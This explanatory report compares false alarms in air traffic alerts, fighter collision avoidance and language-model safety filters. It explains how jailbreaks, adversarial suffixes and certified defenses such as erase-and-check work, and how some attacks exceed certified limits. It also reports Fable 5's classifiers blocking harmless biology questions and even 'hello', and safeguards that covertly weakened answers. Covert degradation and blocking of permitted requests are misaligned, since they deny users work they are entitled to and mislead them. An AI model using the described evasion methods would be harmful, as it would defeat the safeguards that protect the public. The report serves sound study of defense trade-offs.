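In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined the results of 16 studies to estimate how reliable an aid must be to be better than none. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explain the method. Wickens and Dixon made 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. A comparison usually scored 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 if there was no significant difference. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to reliability, defined as

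(true alarms + correct silences) ÷ all cases

The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with an uncertainty range of 63% to 77%. Below 70% reliability, an aid was more likely to worsen performance than to improve it.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter rules for including studies. They also measured the size of each effect, d, as the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. Across 34 comparisons from 12 studies, they found

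d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

This equals zero at a reliability of about 65%, close to the earlier estimate, but the uncertainty ranged from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a threshold.

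A reliability of 70% differs from Coverity's rule that no more than 30% of warnings should be false, because reliability also counts the cases in which an aid is correctly silent. Suppose an aid examines 1,000 cases, of which 10 are faulty, and it detects all 10 but also raises 90 false alarms. It is right in 910 cases, so its reliability is 91%, although 90% of its alarms are false. An aid that never raised an alarm would have a reliability of 99%. Where faults are rare, the 70% threshold is therefore almost no guide to how many false alarms people will tolerate.

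Rein and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their threshold to a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The tool passed if they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had correctly not flagged, and failed if they counted none of them.

They also tested whether the share of alarms that were true predicted how much an aid helped, and found no reliable relationship. In one study they included, 77% of the alarms were false, but people still performed a visual search much better with the aid than without it. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, only 44% of the alarms were false, but performance was much worse.

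### Air traffic controllers

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, and nobody was in danger. Air traffic controllers work with frequent false alarms, and their mistakes can kill people. In the US system that Rein and colleagues describe, a program called Conflict Alert flashes the labels of two aircraft on the controller's radar display when it predicts that they will come too close within the next two or three minutes.

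Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at the centers that handle aircraft between airports were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on how long alerts lasted and whether controllers responded, so an alert could count as a nuisance even if its prediction was reasonable, much as a correct warning can be an effective false positive at Google.

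Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) wrote in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* that investigators had attributed some aircraft collisions partly to the cry-wolf effect. The researchers expected to find the effect among controllers, as others had in health care. Christopher Wickens had also worked on the experiment with Dixon and McCarley and on the 70% estimate, so he had no obvious reason to doubt that false alarms do harm.

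The conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, describes how the researchers examined radar records from around the time of 497 conflict alerts. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long the controller took to respond and whether the aircraft came too close to each other.

Wickens and colleagues found that 47% of the alerts to air traffic controllers were false. But at facilities with a higher share of false alerts, controllers were no more likely to leave true alerts unanswered or respond to them late, and aircraft did not come too close more often. The researchers concluded that the cry-wolf effect appeared to be absent. They noted that controllers often acted before the alert because they were watching the traffic and had already seen the conflict developing.

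This agrees with what Manzey and colleagues found when people could check alarms. A controller can see both aircraft on the radar display and does not have to guess whether an alert is true. The study is therefore weak evidence about people who depend on an alarm to learn of a danger. It also compared existing facilities, and any differences between them in workload, staffing or training could have hidden a modest effect of false alerts.

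Controllers who respond properly despite false alerts may still dislike them. Rein and colleagues evaluated Conflict Probe, a tool that predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and showed its predictions only on a secondary display. The FAA wanted to add them to the main radar display, but controllers generally believed the tool raised too many false or nuisance alerts. Rein and colleagues report a concern that the change would distract controllers and reduce their awareness of the traffic.

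### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has a system for its fighter aircraft that takes control when a crash is imminent. F-16s previously had only a spoken warning to pull up. A former F-16 pilot, writing for the military aviation site Fighter Sweep, recalls that the warning usually came late and that there were some nuisance alarms. A warning also couldn't help a pilot who had lost consciousness in a tight turn.

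The newer Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's combat aircraft, the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and starts a 5 g climb, in which the pilot feels five times the normal force of gravity.

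A false alarm from such a system is far more disruptive than a mistaken warning. Fighter pilots often fly low or dive toward the ground on purpose, and an unexpected climb could ruin an attack or endanger another aircraft flying in close formation. The designers therefore had to meet three requirements, which Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
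2. Do not interfere. It must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets, maneuver in combat and fly in close formation, and it must activate only when this is necessary to prevent a crash.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Avoiding unwanted interventions thus ranks above saving the aircraft. The design paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks the two in the same order and describes how to "basically eliminate nuisances". The requirement is strict, but it is a ranking, not a numerical limit like Google's 10%.

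A system that takes control can meet this requirement more easily, because it does not have to leave time for a person to react. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 200 meters per second and needs 600 meters to pull out. A warning that gives the pilot two seconds to react must sound at 1,000 meters, when many pilots in a deliberate dive are still in no danger. An automatic system can wait until just above 600 meters, and by then a pilot who is awake and paying attention will normally have pulled up.

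Waiting so long leaves little margin for error in the predicted path or the map, so the designers had to make both precise. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tests the system, engineers adjusted the path predictions, recovery maneuvers and height margins after 2010 to protect pilots in more situations and make nuisances less likely. Astrée's developers had likewise used better analysis to reduce false alarms without missing errors.

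*Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (The Aviationist, 2016) describes a recorded case in which a student pilot passed out during a training maneuver that reached 8.4 g. The aircraft went into a steep, uncontrolled descent, and Auto GCAS recovered it.

By May 2020, more than 600 F-16s carried Auto GCAS, and it had saved ten pilots and nine aircraft, according to Defence Blog, a military news site. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The laboratory also states that 75% of F-16 fatalities involve flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these.

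The saves are strong evidence that a system designed to intervene very rarely can still prevent serious accidents. They are weaker evidence about how many false alarms pilots would tolerate, because the totals exclude unnecessary climbs and the Air Force did not compare the system with a version that intervened more readily. Pilots can also override Auto GCAS, so an occasional mistake does not leave them without control of the aircraft.

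## Certified filters for language models and their cost to harmless requests

Unlike Auto GCAS, a filter that screens requests to a language model has to handle deliberate attempts to fool it. In a jailbreak, an attacker rewrites a harmful request so that the system answers it, often by adding apparent nonsense found by automated trial and error. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports that one such attack succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 with only 20 added tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read).

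A certified filter comes with a proof that covers every attack of a stated kind, including attacks nobody has tried yet. A filter trained on known attacks may miss new ones. The two main certified designs, erase-and-check and randomized smoothing, run an ordinary classifier on many altered versions of a prompt. They combine the results differently, which affects how many harmless prompts they block.

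### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues introduced erase-and-check, which starts with a classifier that labels a text harmful or harmless. The designer chooses a maximum erase length, d. In its simplest form, the procedure works as follows:

1. Classify the full prompt.
2. Remove the last token and classify what remains. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Block the prompt if the classifier flagged the full text or any shortened version.

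Suppose the classifier flags a harmful request but passes it when an attacker adds six nonsense tokens to the end. If d is 10, the procedure will at some point remove exactly those six tokens, whichever ones the attacker chose, and the classifier will flag the original request that remains.

If the classifier flags a request P, erase-and-check is guaranteed to flag P followed by any sequence of up to d tokens. If the classifier's answers to the same text vary, erase-and-check is at least as likely to flag the extended prompt as the classifier is to flag P alone.

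This makes the filter easy to evaluate, because its detection rate under attack can't be lower than the classifier's detection rate on plain harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues used AdvBench, a public collection of 520 such requests. The language model Llama 2, instructed to act as the classifier, flagged 92% of them. DistilBERT, a much smaller model they trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests they had kept out of its training. Both figures hold for any erase length.

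An attacker may also insert a block of tokens in the middle of a request or scatter single tokens throughout it. To handle a block, the procedure removes each run of up to d consecutive tokens in turn. To handle scattered tokens, it does the same with every possible set of up to d tokens. For a 14-token prompt and d = 6, the classifier has to check 7 versions in the simplest form of the procedure, 70 for a block and 6,476 for scattered tokens.

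### How false blocks accumulate

Each additional version gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags each version of a harmless prompt with probability 0.1%, and d is 20, so it checks 21 versions. If the errors are independent, the filter blocks the prompt with probability 1 − 0.999²¹, or about 2.1%. If the classifier instead flags either all 21 versions or none, the probability is only 0.1%.

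An error rate of 0.1% is optimistic. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes an uncertified filter, HERALD, that wrongly flags 1.1% to 1.4% of harmless prompts on average across seven test sets, depending on the language model it is built on. With an error rate of 1.2% per version, checking 21 versions would block 1.2% of harmless prompts if the errors coincide and 22% if they are independent.

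A sound analyzer similarly warns if any path it treats as possible appears to contain an error. Its false alarms come from paths that the program can never take, and Airbus eliminated them with a more precise analysis. Erase-and-check raises false alarms about shortened texts that the user never sent. A better classifier prevents some of these, but the guarantee itself causes others.

The question "How do I kill a child process in Linux?" is a harmless one about stopping a computer program. Without its last three words, it becomes "How do I kill a child", which any good classifier should flag. The full question is therefore a harmful request with a short ending added, and the filter is guaranteed to block all such prompts. To let the question through, the designer would have to reduce the erase length or use a classifier that misses the harmful version.

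### False blocks measured in 2023

To measure the effect on ordinary users, Kumar and colleagues had ChatGPT write 520 harmless prompts, such as a request to explain supply and demand. They tested DistilBERT on 120 of these.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Maximum number of tokens | Classifier | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | Up to 30 | Llama 2 | Under 3% |
| At the end | Up to 30 | DistilBERT | Under 2% |
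| In one block anywhere | 10, 20 or 30 | DistilBERT | 1.7% |
| Scattered anywhere | 2 or 4 | DistilBERT | 0% |
| Scattered anywhere | 6 | DistilBERT | 0.8% |

The last row shows that the filter's errors were far from independent. The filter checked thousands of versions of a typical prompt in this test. If its errors had been independent, at a rate of 0.1% per version, it would have blocked almost every prompt, but it blocked only one of the 120.

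Training probably explains much of this. Kumar and colleagues included shortened versions of harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training examples, so it learned that fragments of harmless text are usually harmless. They did not train Llama 2 this way, although they instructed it to answer "not harmful" when a request was unclear or incomplete. Llama 2's accuracy on harmless prompts fell faster when the filter had to cover a block anywhere in the prompt, and they tested blocks of up to 12 tokens.

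These rates probably understate how often the filter would flag harmless prompts in real use. The harmless prompts averaged about 14 tokens, so raising the erase length from 20 to 30 added few new versions. Longer prompts would give the classifier more chances to make an error. ChatGPT also wrote the prompts to be safe and useful, and the published examples cover subjects like solar energy and Halloween, with nothing like the question about child processes. The 1.7% in the table is also imprecise, because it represents two prompts out of 120 and is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 6%.

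Covering six scattered tokens also took 28 seconds per prompt. To save time, Kumar and colleagues tried checking a random 30% of the shortened versions. In the simplest form of the procedure, this caught more than 90% of attacked requests. It should also block no more harmless prompts than the full procedure, because the classifier has fewer chances to err. But it loses the certificate, because it may skip the version with exactly the attacker's tokens removed.

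### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing was originally a method for image classifiers. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the image can affect only some of these labels, so the result is certain to stay the same if the majority is large enough.

Robey (2025), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes an adaptation to text called SmoothLLM, which duplicates a prompt, randomly alters each copy and combines the model's responses. Its certificate relies on the assumption that each attack fails as soon as a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds in practice, because attacks gradually become less successful as more characters change. It proposes a weaker assumption, that attacks fail with a stated probability.

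In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) derived certificates that need no assumption about how attacks behave. In one version, the filter makes many copies of a prompt and hides each token in each copy with 10% probability. It then classifies the copies and blocks the prompt if the share it flags reaches a threshold, t.

Suppose the classifier flags a share p of the copies of a harmful request, and an attacker then replaces r of the tokens. In some copies, all r replaced tokens happen to be hidden. Those copies look exactly as they would have without the attack, so the classifier treats them in the same way. They make up 0.1ʳ of all copies. In the worst case, the attacker fools the classifier on every other copy, so the share it still flags is at least

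p − (1 − 0.1ʳ)

The certificate holds if the guaranteed share is at least t. For instance, if p is 99.95%, that share is 9.95% after one replaced token, 0.95% after two and 0.05% after three.

A majority vote would require more than 50% of copies, so it could not certify this request against even one replaced token. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0046%, or 46 copies in a million. At that threshold, the filter was certified against an average of about 1.6 replaced tokens across three classifiers. Raising the threshold to 1% reduced the average to about 0.9, and raising it to 10% reduced it to zero.

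Because the threshold is so low, the filter works much more like erase-and-check than like a majority vote. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of the altered copies of a harmless prompt, or 1,000 in a million, the filter would block the prompt every time. A majority vote would let it through, because the classifier would pass the other 99.9% of copies.

Kumar and colleagues found the same trade-off when they replaced the rule in erase-and-check with a majority vote. With an added ending of 10 tokens, 10 of the checked versions contain at least part of it, and the classifier might label all of them harmless. A majority vote therefore cannot certify endings longer than half the erase length, while the original rule covers the full length.

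Chen and colleagues tried to limit false blocks by instructing the classifier to label unclear requests as safe. They chose the threshold by testing harmless prompts from MTBench, a standard set of questions for chatbots, and they caution that this does not measure the false-block rate in general. MTBench may also be an easy test, since HERALD flagged none of those prompts with three of the four language models it was built on but wrongly flagged 3% to 6% of the prompts in another harmless collection, Alpaca.

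Hiding or replacing tokens also makes the copies harder to classify, so Chen and colleagues had another model repair each copy first. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes a defense that also alters prompts and then repairs them, meant to balance harmlessness and helpfulness. But repair can change the meaning of a request. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, repair turned a question about how to "hack into" a company's network into one about how to "log into" it.

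### Certified sizes reported in 2025 and 2026

The best token-based filter that Chen and colleagues report is certified against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens on ordinary AdvBench requests when the attacker may replace any token. It uses GPT-4o as the classifier and puts random tokens in place of hidden ones. They report larger averages when requests are repeated several times, and when the attacker cannot change the first ten tokens and the filter adds padding after the request. They tested 50 AdvBench requests and classified a million copies of each. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence rather than certainty because the filter estimates the share of flagged copies from a sample.

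Certification against changes to two tokens is close to a natural limit for short requests. Chen and colleagues estimated that, on average, about three tokens would have to lose their content before a request stopped being harmful. A filter certified against more changes than that must also flag some texts that are no longer harmful.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report much larger numbers. Their filter makes copies of the user's prompt, hides all but a fixed share of the tokens in each, and takes a majority vote across the copies. They trained the underlying model on partly hidden text to help it handle the gaps. They measured the effect on harmless use with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The system answered 96.5% correctly without the defense.

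| Share of tokens kept | Reported average certified size | Reported accuracy on MMLU | Largest size the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14.6 tokens | 94.1% | 0 tokens |
| 50% | 18.4 tokens | 86.5% | 0 tokens |
| 30% | 22.5 tokens | 68.2% | 1 token |

The last column follows from Cheng and colleagues' proof, not their results. The proof gives a stricter condition than the theorem it is meant to establish. Let ρ be the share of copies in which none of the changed tokens appear. The theorem requires the winning side's lead in the vote to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but the proof gives a threshold of 2 − 2ρ.

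A simple count confirms the proof. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, each token appears in 70% of the copies, so an attacker who replaces one token might change the verdict on all of those copies and win the vote. At 50%, the attacker can force a tie. A majority vote can withstand even one replacement only when copies keep less than half of the tokens.

The reported sizes are also implausible for short requests. AdvBench requests, some of which Cheng and colleagues used, average about 16 tokens. If a filter still flagged a 16-token request after any 14 of its tokens were replaced, it would have to flag every 16-token text that shared two tokens with that request in the same positions, and it could hardly avoid blocking many harmless requests.

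The accuracy figures are uncertain too. For the setting that keeps 70% of the tokens, Cheng and colleagues give an MMLU accuracy of 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another. The system can answer a question wrongly without blocking it, so neither figure is a false-block rate. In both tables, accuracy falls when the filter hides more of the text, as one would expect.

Chen and colleagues give a sounder certificate than Cheng and colleagues but do not report a general rate of false blocks. The 2023 results for erase-and-check are therefore still better evidence about false blocks than these newer figures.

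### What a certificate does not guarantee

A sound analyzer can guarantee something about a program's behavior because the rules of the programming language determine exactly when an error such as a division by zero occurs. A certified filter guarantees only that certain changes to a text will not alter its verdict. The equivalent for an analyzer would be a guarantee that if it warns about a program, it will still warn after someone adds 20 lines to the end. Such an analyzer could miss most of the errors in the original program, so Airbus could not have used it to prove that its software was safe.

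Erase-and-check therefore guarantees nothing about harmful requests that the classifier misses without an attack. The theorem would hold even for a classifier that flagged nothing. Llama 2 missed 8% of the AdvBench requests, or about 42 of the 520. DistilBERT recognized all 120 of its test requests, but these came from the same collection as its training examples, so it might still miss a new kind of harmful request.

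The certificate also covers only the kind of change it specifies. Kumar and colleagues cover added tokens but not replaced ones, while Chen and colleagues cover replaced tokens but not added or deleted ones. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies text classifiers, with a stated probability, against a limited number of insertions, deletions and replacements combined, and *CluCERT* (2025) covers synonym replacements. An attacker who rewrites the whole request or translates it will usually exceed such limits.

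Some researchers certify the system's output instead. *C-SafeGen* (2026) checks a response claim by claim as the model writes it and gives an upper bound on the expected risk of unsafe content. The bound applies to the average risk, and methods of this type normally assume that future requests resemble the examples used to calculate it, but attackers have a strong incentive to send requests that don't.

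Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider systems with a narrow task, such as customer support. They bound the probability that such a system produces off-topic text, even under attack, and report that this makes it refuse only slightly more often. Like Astrée's developers, they made the problem easier by narrowing it, but a general assistant can't be narrowed this way.

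Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to tie the guarantee more closely to what a text means. They point out that "harmful behavior" has no natural mathematical definition, so they built one from examples. A classifier turns each text into a long list of numbers before classifying it. Kezins and colleagues took the lists for 10,000 toxic texts, drew a box around them and tested whether the classifier would flag every point in the box. Because the classifier's last step is a weighted sum, they only had to check the corner of the box with the lowest score.

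The boxes lose information in the same way as intervals in a static analyzer. Suppose a classifier computes two numbers, x and y, and flags a text if x − y is greater than 0. Three toxic texts have the values (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2), so each scores 1 and the classifier flags them all. The smallest box around them lets x range from 1 to 3 and y from 0 to 2. The lowest-scoring corner of the box, x = 1 and y = 2, scores −1, although none of the three texts is near it.

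Kezins and colleagues rotated their boxes to fit the data more closely and tried several smaller boxes. For all three classifiers they tested, every set of boxes still contained points that the classifier would pass. They could not turn those points back into text, so nobody knows whether an actual prompt could produce them, and some of the gaps may be false alarms.

They also replaced the boxes with a statistical model of where toxic texts lie, which gives probabilistic guarantees. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false blocks, certified coverage was 90% for the classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for Llama 3.1 and 55% for BERT. BERT reached 100% only at a much lower threshold, which caught every harmful example in the evaluation set. Lowering a threshold can only increase the number of harmless texts that a classifier flags.

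A definition built from examples may also fail to cover new cases. For the Llama 3.1 classifier, a box drawn around 9,900 toxic texts contained 23 of another 100 toxic texts from the same collection. Even if the classifier had flagged every point in that box, the guarantee would not have applied to the other 77.

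## Anthropic's misuse classifiers and their false blocks, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, screens requests with uncertified classifiers. Their use on real users' requests shows how users and a provider react to false blocks. In 2025, Anthropic worked to make false blocks rare. In June 2026, it accepted many more to release a more capable model, then spent much of the next five months reducing them again.

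### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's answer. They are meant to stop people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of what the filters should allow and block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The researchers used Claude to turn this list into many artificial prompts and answers, and trained the filters on them. They added a fixed set of harmless queries to the training examples to limit false blocks.

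Over two months, 183 people attacked an early prototype, and none got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with a single method. But the prototype refused too many harmless queries and needed a lot of computing power. Anthropic concluded that a system with these problems might be safer but might also be impractical to deploy.

The next version reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificially generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which amounts to 19 of the 5,000 real conversations that Anthropic randomly sampled. The rise in refusals was not statistically significant, and some of the extra refusals may have been correct because real conversations include some harmful requests.

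### A cheap check before an expensive one

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to this system, which evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it. In tests, this more than halved the number of serious failures per attack but used about 50% more computing than the earlier pair of filters.

Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages to save compute. The first classifier uses little compute and checks every exchange between user and model. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second, more accurate classifier. Only the second classifier can refuse, so a false alarm from the first uses some extra compute but does not affect the user.

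In one version, the first stage sent about 10% of exchanges to the second stage. Most of these were presumably harmless, so blocking them all at the first stage would have caused many false blocks. A first-stage check used about a third as much compute as a second-stage check, so the two stages together used roughly half as much as running the better second-stage classifier on everything.

The final version uses even less computing. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the language model has already computed while handling the request. The second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing and a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries. In 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness but no method that worked on all the target questions.

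The two-stage design reduces false blocks because both stages must flag an exchange before the system refuses. Erase-and-check needs only one flag to block a prompt, so its false blocks accumulate. The two-stage design, however, lets a harmful request through if either stage misses it. If each stage caught 98% of harmful requests and their misses were independent, the pair would catch about 96%. Cunningham and colleagues limited these misses by setting the first stage to send the vast majority of known attacks to the second.

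For its earlier comparisons, Anthropic set classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well each system resisted attack. Google also set a limit in advance, but on the share of warnings that developers found unhelpful.

### What the 0.05% counts

Anthropic's web page gives 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues call it a flag rate on production traffic, which includes harmful requests. They measured it in a shadow deployment, where the system judged real traffic but its verdicts did not affect users. The figure therefore does not measure how users would have reacted.

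Even so, the 0.05% figure is a useful upper limit. Almost all traffic is presumably harmless, so the false-block rate cannot be much higher than that, and it is lower if some of the flags were correct.

Most of the flags could still be false. The system would flag 500 of every million exchanges. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, 100 flags would be correct and 400, or 80%, would be false. If one in 100,000 were harmful, 98% of the flags would be false.

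Anthropic describes the newer system's 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. The comparison is rough because the older figure is a rise in refusals across a sample of conversations, while the newer one is the share of a month's traffic that the newer system flagged on a different Claude model.

### Claude Fable 5 and its fallbacks

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and was for a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Because the model was unusually good at cybersecurity and biology, Anthropic extended Fable 5's classifiers far beyond weapons. They covered offensive cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers).

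When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. It is milder than a refusal because the user still gets an answer, though possibly a worse one.

Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew it would block some harmless requests at first.

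According to Anthropic, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct triggers as well as false ones, and it is a rate per session rather than per request. For example, if 1,000 sessions had 100 requests each and 50 of the sessions had at least one fallback, the session rate would be 5%. The request rate would be 0.05% if each of those 50 sessions had a single fallback, and 5% if every request in them fell back. A session rate of 5% is therefore compatible with the 0.05% request rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, and also with a rate 100 times higher.

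The average also combines users who never encountered the safeguards with others who could hardly use the model. A small, unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, ran Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam collection, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
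| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The false blocks in this test were concentrated in particular subjects, so the overall rate of 36% depends on which subjects the tester chose. With only 15 questions per subject, the true block rate for high-school biology could have been as low as about 80%.

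In this test, run through the coding tool Claude Code, a blocked request returned an error message instead of an answer. The tester warned that one such error could halt a larger automated job.

Users filed many bug reports. According to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, one came from Mike Famulare, a scientist who models diseases at the Gates Foundation. He reported that essentially every session on his account switched to Opus 4.8 at the first message, including one where he had typed only "hello!".

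### Hidden safeguards and an apology

Anthropic treated requests about developing advanced language models differently. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safeguards for this work would not be visible to the user. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, for example because the system had modified the user's prompt. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

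The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis and others called this "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologized on June 11, two days after the launch, and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did in cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic had to withdraw the hidden safeguards within days, although they affected far less traffic than many filters do. The number of blocks was evidently not what angered people most. A user who is not told that an answer was deliberately weakened may blame the model or trust a bad result, and has no reason to rephrase the request, switch to another model or report a mistake. Anthropic maintained that the safeguards had very few false positives, but the people affected could not check this.

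In its apology, Anthropic warned that making the safeguards visible would mean more false blocks until the classifiers improved. It explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it to learn what triggers it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower. The company also promised in the statement to make its biology and cybersecurity classifiers trigger less often on harmless requests.

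### Suspension and a wider safety margin

On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the order barred foreign nationals from accessing the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

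The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

Anthropic had found that several weaker models could reproduce the results in the Amazon report, and it argued that the method had exposed no dangerous ability unique to Fable 5, but it still tightened the filter. Customers' complaints usually push a supplier to loosen its tool, as they did at Coverity. Here the government noticed a miss, and Anthropic's best public model was unavailable for more than two weeks. A supplier that faces such a penalty has a strong reason to accept false blocks.

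Many of Fable 5's false blocks were also intentional. Anthropic's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless. The company calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and harmful ones normally score at least 70. If an attacker can lower a harmful request's score by up to 20 points, the classifier has to block everything from 50 upward to catch it. This 20-point margin also blocks every harmless request that scores between 50 and 70. A certified classifier would come with a proof that no attack of a stated kind could lower the score by more than 20 points. Anthropic instead had to judge from testing how wide to make its own margin.

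Some users mistook the blocks for a decline in the model itself. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a developer's blog, many people thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned in July. An outside benchmarking firm then found that the model was the same, but that a classifier was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### Fewer blocks from August to November

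On August 7, Anthropic loosened the biology filter. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false blocks. The alternative was to delay the launch by weeks or months while Anthropic refined the filter.

To make the filter more precise, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, so users could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

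Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the excessive blocking had become a running joke. Users had also reported that some sessions stopped mid-task.

Anthropic has described the 85% cut in two ways. In August, it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to how often the filter triggered on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose the old filter produced 1,000 fallbacks, 900 on harmless questions and 100 on requests that Anthropic still wants to block, and the new filter still blocks those 100. If all fallbacks fell by 85%, 150 remain, and false blocks fell from 900 to 50, or by 94%. If only false blocks fell by 85%, 135 of them remain, and total fallbacks fell by 76.5%.

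It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a looser blocking threshold, which reduces false blocks but also lets more misuse through. Anthropic reports that the new classifier better distinguishes harmless from risky questions and still generally triggers on harmful ones, but it does not give miss rates from before and after the change.

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that let users ask Fable to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. In its summary, Anthropic presents the whole 60% as a reduction in false positives, even though the filter was supposed to block requests to find vulnerabilities under the old policy.

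The same announcement allows an estimate of how much the remaining blocks reduced the number of completed tasks. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Paddo attributes the 5.1-point difference to cybersecurity safeguards that intervened in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If so, the safeguards prevented Fable from completing about one in 12 of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Opus 4.8 took over the blocked tasks and presumably solved some of them, so the loss would otherwise have been greater.

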